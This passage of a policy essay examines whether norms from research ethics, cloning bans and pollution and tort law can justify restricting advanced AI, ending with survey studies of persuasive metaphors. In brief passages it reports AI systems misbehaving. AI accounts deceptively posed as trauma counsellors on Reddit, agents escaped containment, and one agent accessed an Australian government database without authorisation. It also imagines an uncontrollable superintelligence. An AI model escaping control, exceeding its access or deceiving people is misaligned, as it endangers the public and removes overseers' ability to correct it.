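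In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich were held to the stricter, academic version of the rule. They had used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum devoted to changing people's minds, without telling its members. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. When the moderators found out, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the team agreed not to publish. Commercial chatbots argue with far more people every day, but no review board has to approve those conversations.

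### Who the subjects are

People who use an AI product have at least clicked on something, and defenders of the companies sometimes treat that as consent. For an ordinary chatbot, that may be enough for adults who roughly understand what they are using. But it cannot be consent to everything the company does next. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to the building of superintelligence. Many people also use AI at work because their employer expects it.

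The greater difficulty is that research ethics protects the people who take part in a study, but offers much less protection to people who never use the product. Under American rules, review boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. The harms that worry people most about AI are largely of that kind. Stanford University has tried to fill the gap by requiring some AI researchers to explain the risks of their work to society before they receive internal grants. The scheme reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, but it has no power over companies.

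Anthropic's preliminary share prospectus, which Radar Digital reports the company filed in October 2026, shows the difference between these groups unusually clearly. In it, the company warns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that its precautions may not prevent them. Securities law requires such warnings so that investors can decide whether to accept the risk, but people who decline to buy the shares are exposed to the same catastrophe as those who buy them.

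*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined solution that would extend consent to bystanders. Under a future taboo, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) could not do anything that affects a human being who has not agreed beforehand. It could suggest actions for people to approve, or act on its own inside a closed setting. Narrow systems, such as the software that ranks social media posts, would be exempt. The rule would suit a robot that needed to cross somebody's garden, but it would help less against a system that had escaped control, because that system would not ask for permission.

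The research norm can also have implications that campaigners did not intend. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests that if AI systems may be conscious, experimenters should ask whether the systems can consent, and borrow from the rules that protect human and animal subjects. Anyone who accepts this could end up treating both the people who use AI and the AI systems as experimental subjects.

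### Can a population consent?

Consent in medicine is individual. A patient can refuse a trial even if every other patient on the ward has joined it, and no government may enroll a prisoner without the prisoner's consent. If the same rule applied to a risk that everyone shares, each of eight billion people would have a veto, and somebody would certainly use it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can give informed consent to superintelligence, because nobody can explain or predict what it would do. He concludes that building it is unethical. The reasoning is valid if individual consent is the right test, but it would rule out superintelligence even if everyone wanted it.

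Most people who make the argument turn to collective consent instead. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should help make it, and proposes letting citizens deliberate on how companies use data and what their algorithms are designed to achieve. *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, asks when the rest of the world consented to AI and calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

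In November 2016, voters in the Florida Keys held an advisory vote on whether a British company, Oxitec, should release genetically modified mosquitoes there to reduce the number that carry disease. About 58% of voters across the county were in favour, but about 65% were against in Key Haven, the suburb where the company planned to release the insects. Oxitec ran its trial in other parts of the Keys in 2021. The idea of consent does not settle whether the county's vote or the suburb's should have counted.

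For AI, the same difficulty exists between countries. If American voters approved a superintelligence that might kill everyone, they would be consenting on behalf of Kenyans and Norwegians, who had no vote. A global vote would avoid this, but nobody has a way to hold one.

Appealing to collective consent also changes the norm the argument borrows. The Nuremberg Code does not let a majority authorise an experiment on an unwilling minority, whereas democratic principles often do, subject to people's rights. Torres's complaint is democratic, so its conclusion depends on what the public would choose. Torres is confident that voters would end the whole enterprise, and cites polls such as a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people can be concerned about a technology without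 wanting to abolish it, and Torres quotes another survey in which 43% of American employees still view AI favourably. The public might reject superintelligence but keep chatbots, or it might approve both, in which case Torres would need a different argument.

One practical advantage of the democratic version is that people can accept it without believing the warnings of extinction. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the critic James O'Sullivan treats those warnings as politics presented as prediction, since the loudest come from people building the systems. But he also objects to a few technologists deciding everyone's future, so he could join a campaign about consent, though probably not one that compared AI with nerve gas.

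### Conditions instead of consent

If nobody could introduce a technology without everyone's agreement, there would be no cars, power stations or aeroplanes. Each exposed people to dangers that they had not accepted and that engineers did not yet understand. Campaigners can reply that they mean only technologies that might kill everyone. This is reasonable, but the Nuremberg Code gives limited support for that distinction. Its clause on death covers experiments that researchers believe will kill or disable somebody, whereas the forecast about AI is that it may. For less certain dangers, the Code requires the risk to be in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem. AI companies would welcome that argument, since they expect to cure diseases.

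Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, offers a better answer in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He agrees that introducing a new technology is a social experiment. People cannot learn all its effects beforehand, and by the time they do, the technology may be hard to change. But he thinks individual informed consent is the wrong requirement for an experiment on a whole society, partly because it lets one person stop something that would benefit everyone else. He instead proposes 16 conditions on the experiment itself, derived from the principles doctors use: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly.

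Some of his conditions concern how the experiment proceeds. The experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn what they need. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor the results, expand the experiment gradually, avoid making society dependent on the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions replace individual consent. Subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people need extra protection. Any harm should be reversible, and if it isn't, the experimenters should compensate for it.

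The objection about cars doesn't hold under these conditions, and some kinds of AI meet them much better than others. A company meets many of them if it releases a modest chatbot to a few thousand users, watches what happens and can switch it off. ChatGPT expanded less gradually after OpenAI released it in 2022, reaching an estimated 100 million users within two months, but OpenAI could still change or withdraw it. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can no longer stop its use, because anyone may have a copy.

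An uncontrollable superintelligence would fail almost all of van de Poel's conditions. Nobody could contain it, stop it or withdraw from its effects, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. A company that expected to keep control would dispute this, so the disagreement about forecasts remains. But under van de Poel's account, the company would have to show that it met the conditions before going ahead. Before exploding the first atomic bomb in 1945, American physicists calculated whether it might set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not, although they asked nobody outside the project for permission. AI developers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence.

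Van de Poel therefore refutes the simple argument from consent and offers a more precise one, which leads to a conditional prohibition much like the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. But his framework is a poor basis for grafting, because few people outside universities have heard of its 16 conditions. The Nuremberg Code, by contrast, is associated with a crime that nearly everyone condemns.

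### A ban before the first clone

Advocates who want a firmer prohibition often cite human cloning. A footnote in the 2023 letter on AI experiments listed human cloning and changes to inheritable human genes among the technologies that society had paused.

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. People immediately imagined copies of human beings, and within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead", and allows no exceptions. It took effect in 2001 for the countries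 that had ratified it. Britain and Germany did not sign because neither had joined the parent convention. Britain thought some of its rules on embryo research too strict, while many Germans thought the convention too lax.

The European protocol bans cloning because deliberately making identical people treats them as instruments and so offends human dignity. An American ethics commission reached a similar practical conclusion in 1997, but mainly on safety grounds, since cloned animals so often died or were born deformed. It recommended a law that would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. If cloning became safe, the American reason for a ban would no longer apply but the European one would, just as the argument from dignity against autonomous weapons would still apply if their sensors improved.

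In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations, and hardly any government disagreed. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and Belgium wanted to allow. The treaty talks failed, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", wording that each side could interpret as it liked. A similar dispute kept a federal ban from passing the US Senate.

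Advocates of a wider cloning ban tried to extend an accepted norm to a case that many governments did not think it covered, and they lost a treaty they could probably have had. AI campaigners who agree on superintelligence but disagree about whether to restrict ordinary models face a similar temptation.

The norm against human reproductive cloning has held without a global treaty. About 70 countries prohibit the practice, and no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never allowed independent scientists to test the claim. Technical difficulty has also helped prevent human cloning, but it is becoming less of an obstacle, and in January 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two macaques.

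### The gene-edited babies

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the related norm against editing genes that children inherit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had recruited couples in which the father carried the virus, and the consent form described the project as developing an AIDS vaccine. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, many of them at a conference in Hong Kong where he had come to present his results. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born.

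China then changed its criminal law to forbid implanting edited or cloned human embryos. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on inheritable editing, but governments did not agree on one. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended standards and ways to report suspect research. Many countries had already prohibited inheritable editing, so the scandal strengthened enforcement more than it changed the rule.

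He Jiankui had found some encouragement in a 2017 report by the American national academies, which said that trials of inheritable gene editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions. His application for ethical approval cited the report as though the academies had given their consent, which they had not, and his project met few of the conditions. If a prohibition ends when certain conditions are met, someone has to decide whether they have been, and an ambitious scientist may decide in his own favour. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence has the same weakness, and the people who might make that decision are much richer.

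### What AI lacks

Opponents of cloning could appeal to human dignity, an objection that did not depend on forecasts and that many people felt without needing an argument. Opponents of superintelligence have no such settled reaction to draw on. Some people feel that living under a machine's direction would be degrading, however benevolent the machine, while others would find it restful. The objection from degradation would hold even if engineers solved the problem of control. But most public arguments against superintelligence still rest on danger, and would weaken if companies could show that it was safe.

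The two cases also differ in commercial demand. Few people want a cloned child, and infertile couples usually have other options, so a ban on human cloning required almost nobody to give up anything they had. Animal cloning, which uses the same technique, has spread readily where it is legal and customers will pay. A company in Texas clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and Argentine breeders have produced whole teams of cloned polo ponies. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, and governments expect the technology to bring growth and military power.

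The cloning norm also had a profession to enforce it. In the late 1990s only a few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists depended on public funders, journals and medical licensing bodies, any of which could end a career, as He Jiankui found. The most advanced AI also comes from a small number of organisations, which in principle should make them easier to supervise. But these organisations publish on their own websites, hire many of the experts who might otherwise judge them, and pay for their own research, so Bengio's dozen people do not need outside grants.

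Inheritable gene editing may show what happens to such a norm once investors take an interest. In late 2025 the San Francisco start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe enough to use for preventing inherited disease. The company promised not to proceed unless its research showed that the technique could be made safe enough. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

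## AI and pollution

A factory owner whose smoke damages a neighbour's orchard means no harm. The owner makes something people want, keeps the profit and leaves the neighbour with the damage, which economists call an external cost. Some lawyers and campaigners think the risk of an AI catastrophe is also an external cost, because a company would collect the gains from a powerful model while everyone shared the danger. Pollution law suits this argument better than research ethics does, because its main purpose is to protect bystanders. But it seldom bans an activity outright, so it is an odd choice for people who want AI development to stop.

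### The established norms

A standard example, given by the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is a railway whose engines throw out sparks that burn the woods beside the line. If the railway never pays for the trees, it has too little reason to prevent the fires. Pigou favoured taxing activities that do this kind of damage. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle, which at first meant only that firms should pay for the pollution controls that governments required. Governments later extended it to cover the damage pollution causes. Under the American toxic-waste law of 1980, a company may have to clean up a site it contaminated even if it was careful and broke no rule at the time.

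Polluters can also harm people in another country. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington state. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal had no international ruling on air pollution to follow, so it grafted the rule onto US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, including Georgia's complaint about fumes from copper works in Tennessee. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called a broader version of the rule part of international law, but left open whether a state might use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence.

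AI has already caused a small cross-border incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, lists an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australia could in principle complain to the United States under the Trail rule, but it would have to show serious injury.

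For larger dangers, advocates have a better text in the articles on preventing transboundary harm, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles cover activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is very close to what people who fear an AI catastrophe worry about. The articles would have governments authorise such activities beforehand, assess the risk and notify countries that might be harmed. However, they are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A lawyer for an AI company could argue that software has no such consequences. If a chatbot's advice started an epidemic, the harm would be physical, but the lawyer could still blame the person who took the advice.

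The precautionary principle applies before anyone has proved that an activity is harmful. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version does not shift the burden of proof. Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted to place the burden on whoever proposes the activity, as the landmine campaign had placed it on armies. The European Union's chemicals law of 2006 partly does this by requiring manufacturers to supply safety data before they sell most substances.

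The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version gives no guidance, because caution has risks too. An AI company can say that if its work is delayed, patients will die whom its models would have helped to cure. That is a serious argument against slowing medical AI, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction, since a world that waits too long for a cure can still find one later.

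### Limits, charges and a few bans

The Trail tribunal awarded the United States compensation and limited how much sulphur the smelter could emit, but it let the smelter stay open, and it is still running. Most pollution rules since then work similarly. Regulators accept some pollution from a power station because people want the electricity, but the station needs a permit for a set quantity of sulphur dioxide, may have to buy allowances for its carbon, and pays if it spills something.

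The ozone treaty is the best-known exception. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has since joined, governments agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut it by half. In 1990, with much stronger evidence that CFCs caused the hole, they agreed to phase the gases out.

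This history should encourage people who want to restrict AI, because governments acted before the evidence was complete and turned their limits into a ban within three years. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. But chemists can define a CFC by its formula and measure the ozone overhead, while no instrument measures how close the world is to losing control of AI. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, also expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. Companies that want superintelligence would not regard a narrower medical AI as a substitute.

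Limits on quantity also suit CFCs much better than they suit AI models that could cause a catastrophe. Each tonne of CFCs did a little damage, so halving the tonnage helped a good deal. But a single AI model might cause a disaster. If a government allowed ten dangerous models instead of twenty, fewer models could cause one, but each of the ten would be as dangerous as before.

Advocates can therefore use the pollution analogy to argue for liability, licences and limits, but it is a poor basis for a taboo. Charging people for a harm may even make them more comfortable causing it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of a service. An AI company that pays for the risk it creates might similarly treat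 the charge as the price of creating it.

### Three kinds of AI pollution

Advocates compare AI to pollution in at least three senses, and catastrophic risk is the least familiar of them.

Many more people complain about false or machine-written content. The linguist Emily Bender has compared synthetic text on the web to an oil spill. Programmers compare text from before ChatGPT to steel made before 1945. Nuclear tests left traces of radioactivity in later steel, so makers of sensitive instruments salvaged older metal from sunken ships. Similarly, some developers now value the older text because models trained mostly on the output of other models tend to get worse.

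The polluter-pays principle works badly here because the polluter is hard to identify. A company made the model, a user wrote the prompt and a platform spread the result. The quantity of content is also a poor guide to the harm, since one forged recording of a candidate may do more harm than a million product descriptions. Governments also have to respect free speech. They have mostly turned to labels, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it.

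Data centres pollute in the ordinary sense. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, with AI driving much of the growth. In June 2025 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, threatened to sue Elon Musk's company xAI for running gas turbines without permits at a data centre in Memphis. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines the next month. The NAACP did not need to graft a new norm onto an established prohibition, because the Clean Air Act already covers turbines.

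These complaints can reinforce one another by bringing people together. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has a website that advertises its work on how AI "is harming our planet" and also carries *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), its press release about bioweapons and cyberattacks. The group has also campaigned against faked videos of politicians. Data centres need planning permission and power lines, so opponents of AI can contest local decisions about them. In December 2025, Senator Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to slow AI down.

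The different complaints about AI pollution conflict when somebody has to write a rule. A company can respond to the complaint about emissions with solar panels and the one about false content with a watermark, and then train exactly the same model. Environmental rules might even push developers towards methods that need less electricity, which would make powerful AI cheaper to build. Many people who hear "AI pollution" will also think of power stations, so anyone who uses the term for the risk of extinction will have to explain it. A campaign about extinction can probably gain allies from the environmental complaint, but using the same vocabulary probably makes its message less clear.

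### Putting a price on a small chance of disaster

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a new model. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster costing other people $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year. The company owns $100 billion in assets.

The expected harm to others is the probability multiplied by the damage, or 0.001 × $30 trillion, which is $30 billion. That is three times what the company gains from the release. A $30 billion charge, payable before the release, would make the company bear that cost, and it would then keep the model private.

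Suppose instead that the law makes the company pay for all the harm, but only after a disaster. The company can lose no more than the $100 billion it owns, so with a 0.001 chance of disaster it expects to pay $100 million, and it goes ahead. Its liability covers one three-hundredth of the harm. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because ordering it to pay more would make no difference. The worst disasters might also leave no court to hear the case.

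The low payment also discourages safety work. Say the company could reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 by spending another $2 billion:

| | No extra safety work | $2 billion of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm to others | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Company's expected gain if it pays only after a disaster | $9.9 billion | $7.99 billion |
| Company's expected gain if it pays the charge beforehand | −$20 billion | $5 billion |

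A company that pays afterwards skips the safety work, because spending $2 billion would save it only $90 million in expected damages, while one that pays beforehand does the work and releases the safer model. The charge bans nothing and lets the company decide how to make the model safer, which the company should know more about than a regulator.

But someone has to estimate the probability, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of 1,000. The charge for the original model would be $300 billion at a probability of 1 in 100 and $300 million at 1 in 100,000. If the harm is extinction, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss is $80 quadrillion. Even a 1 in 8 million chance of that loss would produce a charge equal to the company's $10 billion gain. For anyone who accepts those figures, the charge amounts to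 a ban on any model with a noticeable chance of killing everyone.

AI companies can object that outsiders also receive benefits they do not pay for. If the model brought patients and other companies an extra $40 billion, releasing it would be worthwhile on average even without the safety work, yet the charge would prevent the release. Pollution law usually makes no allowance for such benefits, so a smelter cannot subtract the value of cheap zinc from its neighbours' losses. Governments could subsidise the benefits separately, but the objection to charging for harms alone is fair.

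### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has turned this reasoning into a detailed proposal based on tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces him as mainly a specialist in climate law.

An injured person normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points to an exception for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under a rule called strict liability, people who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same class. The rule comes largely from an English case of the 1860s, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded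 a neighbour's mine. The judges held that a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage if it does. AI agents that get out of a test environment closely fit that description.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm would come from disasters where compensation is impossible. He therefore wants courts to make companies pay earlier, by awarding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

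In the example above, suppose the original model has an even chance of causing a smaller accident, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers. If the court then charges $60 billion in punitive damages, the company expects to pay half, or $30 billion, which is the right amount. The company owns $100 billion, so it can afford the full $60 billion. But if the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 in 10, the damages would have to be $300 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. The method works for this company only if a smaller accident has at least a 30% chance of happening, so it doesn't work for a danger that comes without warning.

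Insurance would help fill the gap. Weil would make developers carry liability insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2026. With $200 billion of cover, the company in the example could pay the larger sum, and its insurer would have a strong reason to inspect the model. Insurers may not be able to cover much more. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

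In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that his plan needs new law, because American courts generally require proof of negligence and keep punitive damages low. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss. A $60 billion award for a $100 million accident would be 600 times the loss. Weil adds that his critics mostly doubt the catastrophic risk or the plan's chances of passing, and seldom dispute its logic.

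Weil accepts one criticism of the argument's logic. In a comment on the same post, he agrees that liability might lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that people sue over "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". A developer might teach its agents to leave hospitals alone while doing nothing about whatever made them disobey. Weil would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe. That is sensible, but a jury would have to decide which accidents those are, and AI researchers still disagree about that.

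Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give tort law a smaller role, as a "gap-filler" until governments have proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of advanced AI. The arithmetic partly supports both views. Liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions no regulator has thought of, but it depends on smaller accidents that give warning and on companies that can pay damages. A licence applies before anything has gone wrong. Pollution law uses both. An oil tanker, for example, must pass inspections and carry insurance.

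### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The nonprofits want much more than Weil does. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they ask the judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI. The companies could keep selling their existing systems, so the order would be a freeze, like the first step of the Montreal Protocol.

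The nonprofits sued under California's law against unfair competition, which suits grafting unusually well. The state's courts say that it "borrows" violations of other laws, so a plaintiff can point to a rule from elsewhere and ask a judge to stop a business from breaking it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

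- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- building superintelligence, or AI about as capable as a person;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain.

The claim about hacking is the easiest to tie to existing law, because breaking into computers is already a crime, though prosecutors normally have to prove intent. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely there on broader ideas, chiefly public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. People used it against smoke and sewage long before environmental agencies existed, and Georgia relied on much the same principle against the copper works. California's definition includes anything "injurious to health" or that obstructs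 the free use of property. The nonprofits follow that definition closely, and Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

The complaint first lists past incidents, including the July escape of OpenAI's agents, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. These warnings matter legally as well as rhetorically. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it while knowing that it was dangerous. In that case, however, the paint was already on the walls. A court can stop a nuisance before it happens, but judges usually want to see that the harm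 is likely, and executives' guesses about the end of the world are weak evidence. Courts in other states have also been less receptive to nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, saying that nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately reply. As of 13 November, none of the companies had filed a response, and no court had ruled.

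OpenAI's response to another case suggests one possible defence. Florida sued the company in June, asking a court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance", in the words of the Florida Department of Legal Affairs. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the entire industry instead of one company. A smelter's owner could not excuse its fumes on the grounds that a neighbouring smelter also polluted. But if a rival in another country would build the same dangerous model anyway, an order against five American companies removes less of the danger than it seems to. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined because of this same problem.

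Hetzscholdt sympathises with the nonprofits and thinks they have good evidence of danger, but he thinks it will be much harder for them to show that a judge may halt a whole technology because of it. He adds that engineers can keep many things within safe limits without fully understanding or predicting them.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they are entitled to sue. This is difficult when everyone shares a danger equally, because courts ask how it has harmed the plaintiff in particular. A Hawaii resident named Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had made them safer. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he called deploying these systems an unreasonable interference with public rights. He also relied on the public trust doctrine, under which a government holds shores and waters on behalf of everyone.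 According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge dismissed the case in September 2025 because Hunt had not shown a sufficient injury of his own, but allowed him to rewrite every claim except the public trust claim.

The nonprofits have prepared for this by saying they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association suing a health insurer. State officials have an easier time because they can sue on behalf of the public. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over harm to users. They too want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

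Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face a different kind of lawsuit. Bot Mutiny mentions one, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to hold back AI development.

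## Survey experiments on whether such comparisons persuade

Advocates who compare AI to nuclear weapons, human experimentation or pollution hope that the comparison will change people's minds. The history of earlier campaigns cannot show whether it will. Campaigners compared landmines to weapons of mass destruction before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but several other things also helped their cause, so we cannot tell how much difference the comparison made.

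A randomised survey avoids this problem, but only for a narrow question. Researchers randomly assign people to read a text that contains a comparison or the same text without it. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the comparison is very probably the reason. But most such surveys ask members of the public for their opinions only once, a few minutes after they read the text. The diplomats who negotiated weapons bans had instructions and military advisers, and heard both sides for years. A comparison that doesn't persuade ordinary readers might still give a foreign minister a reason to act, and readers may forget a persuasive one within a week.

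### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on comparisons are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were the same. The researchers had already asked 28 other people how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to hunt and cage the beast, but they wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading.

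The students' ideas about crime followed the same pattern. Among those who read a description of crime as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read a description of it as a virus. The others mostly wanted social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that had influenced them most, and the great majority pointed to the statistics.

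Advocates of AI rules hope for something similar, because each of their comparisons suggests a remedy. People who think of AI as a weapon may want bans and inspectors, while those who think of it as pollution may want limits and charges.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online. A single word at the start of the report, "beast" or "virus", produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for the word before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also changed which information people wanted to look up, unless it came in the report's last sentence. The researchers concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand whatever they read next. They reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

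Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test and added a group who read only that crime was a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked about policies before people read the report. Each of the first three experiments had about 250 participants, too few to detect a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. The metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the largest, 53% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for a virus and 56% for a problem. In the two experiments that asked beforehand, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Without a neutral version, researchers studying AI messages could easily mistake the effect of the subject for the effect of a comparison.

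Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch schemes, as enforcement in 2011 but as closer to social reform in 2014. After they reclassified it, the combined data from Steen's largest experiment and a new one of their own showed a small effect, with 34% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 30% after "virus". Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is a weak way to defend a finding, even with new ratings to justify it. They therefore ran another experiment, with 521 people and only two options, more police patrols or better education. In that experiment, 61% chose patrols after "beast" and 53% after "virus", which is borderline evidence in a sample of that size.

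In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor mattered more than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In the 2015 experiment with two options, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 percentage points, while people given different metaphors differed by fewer than eight. If such comparisons change opinions at all, they probably do so by a few points.

A graft also requires readers to accept more than a metaphor does, because it claims that an existing moral rule covers a new case. Calling crime a virus doesn't imply that rules about viruses apply to burglars. Grafting might work better than a metaphor because it draws on a moral judgement that people already hold, or worse because opponents can dispute whether the rule applies.

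### What changes minds about killer robots

Researchers have tested both the name and the reasoning of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Critics accused the campaign of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking half about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference and that most people opposed the weapons either way.

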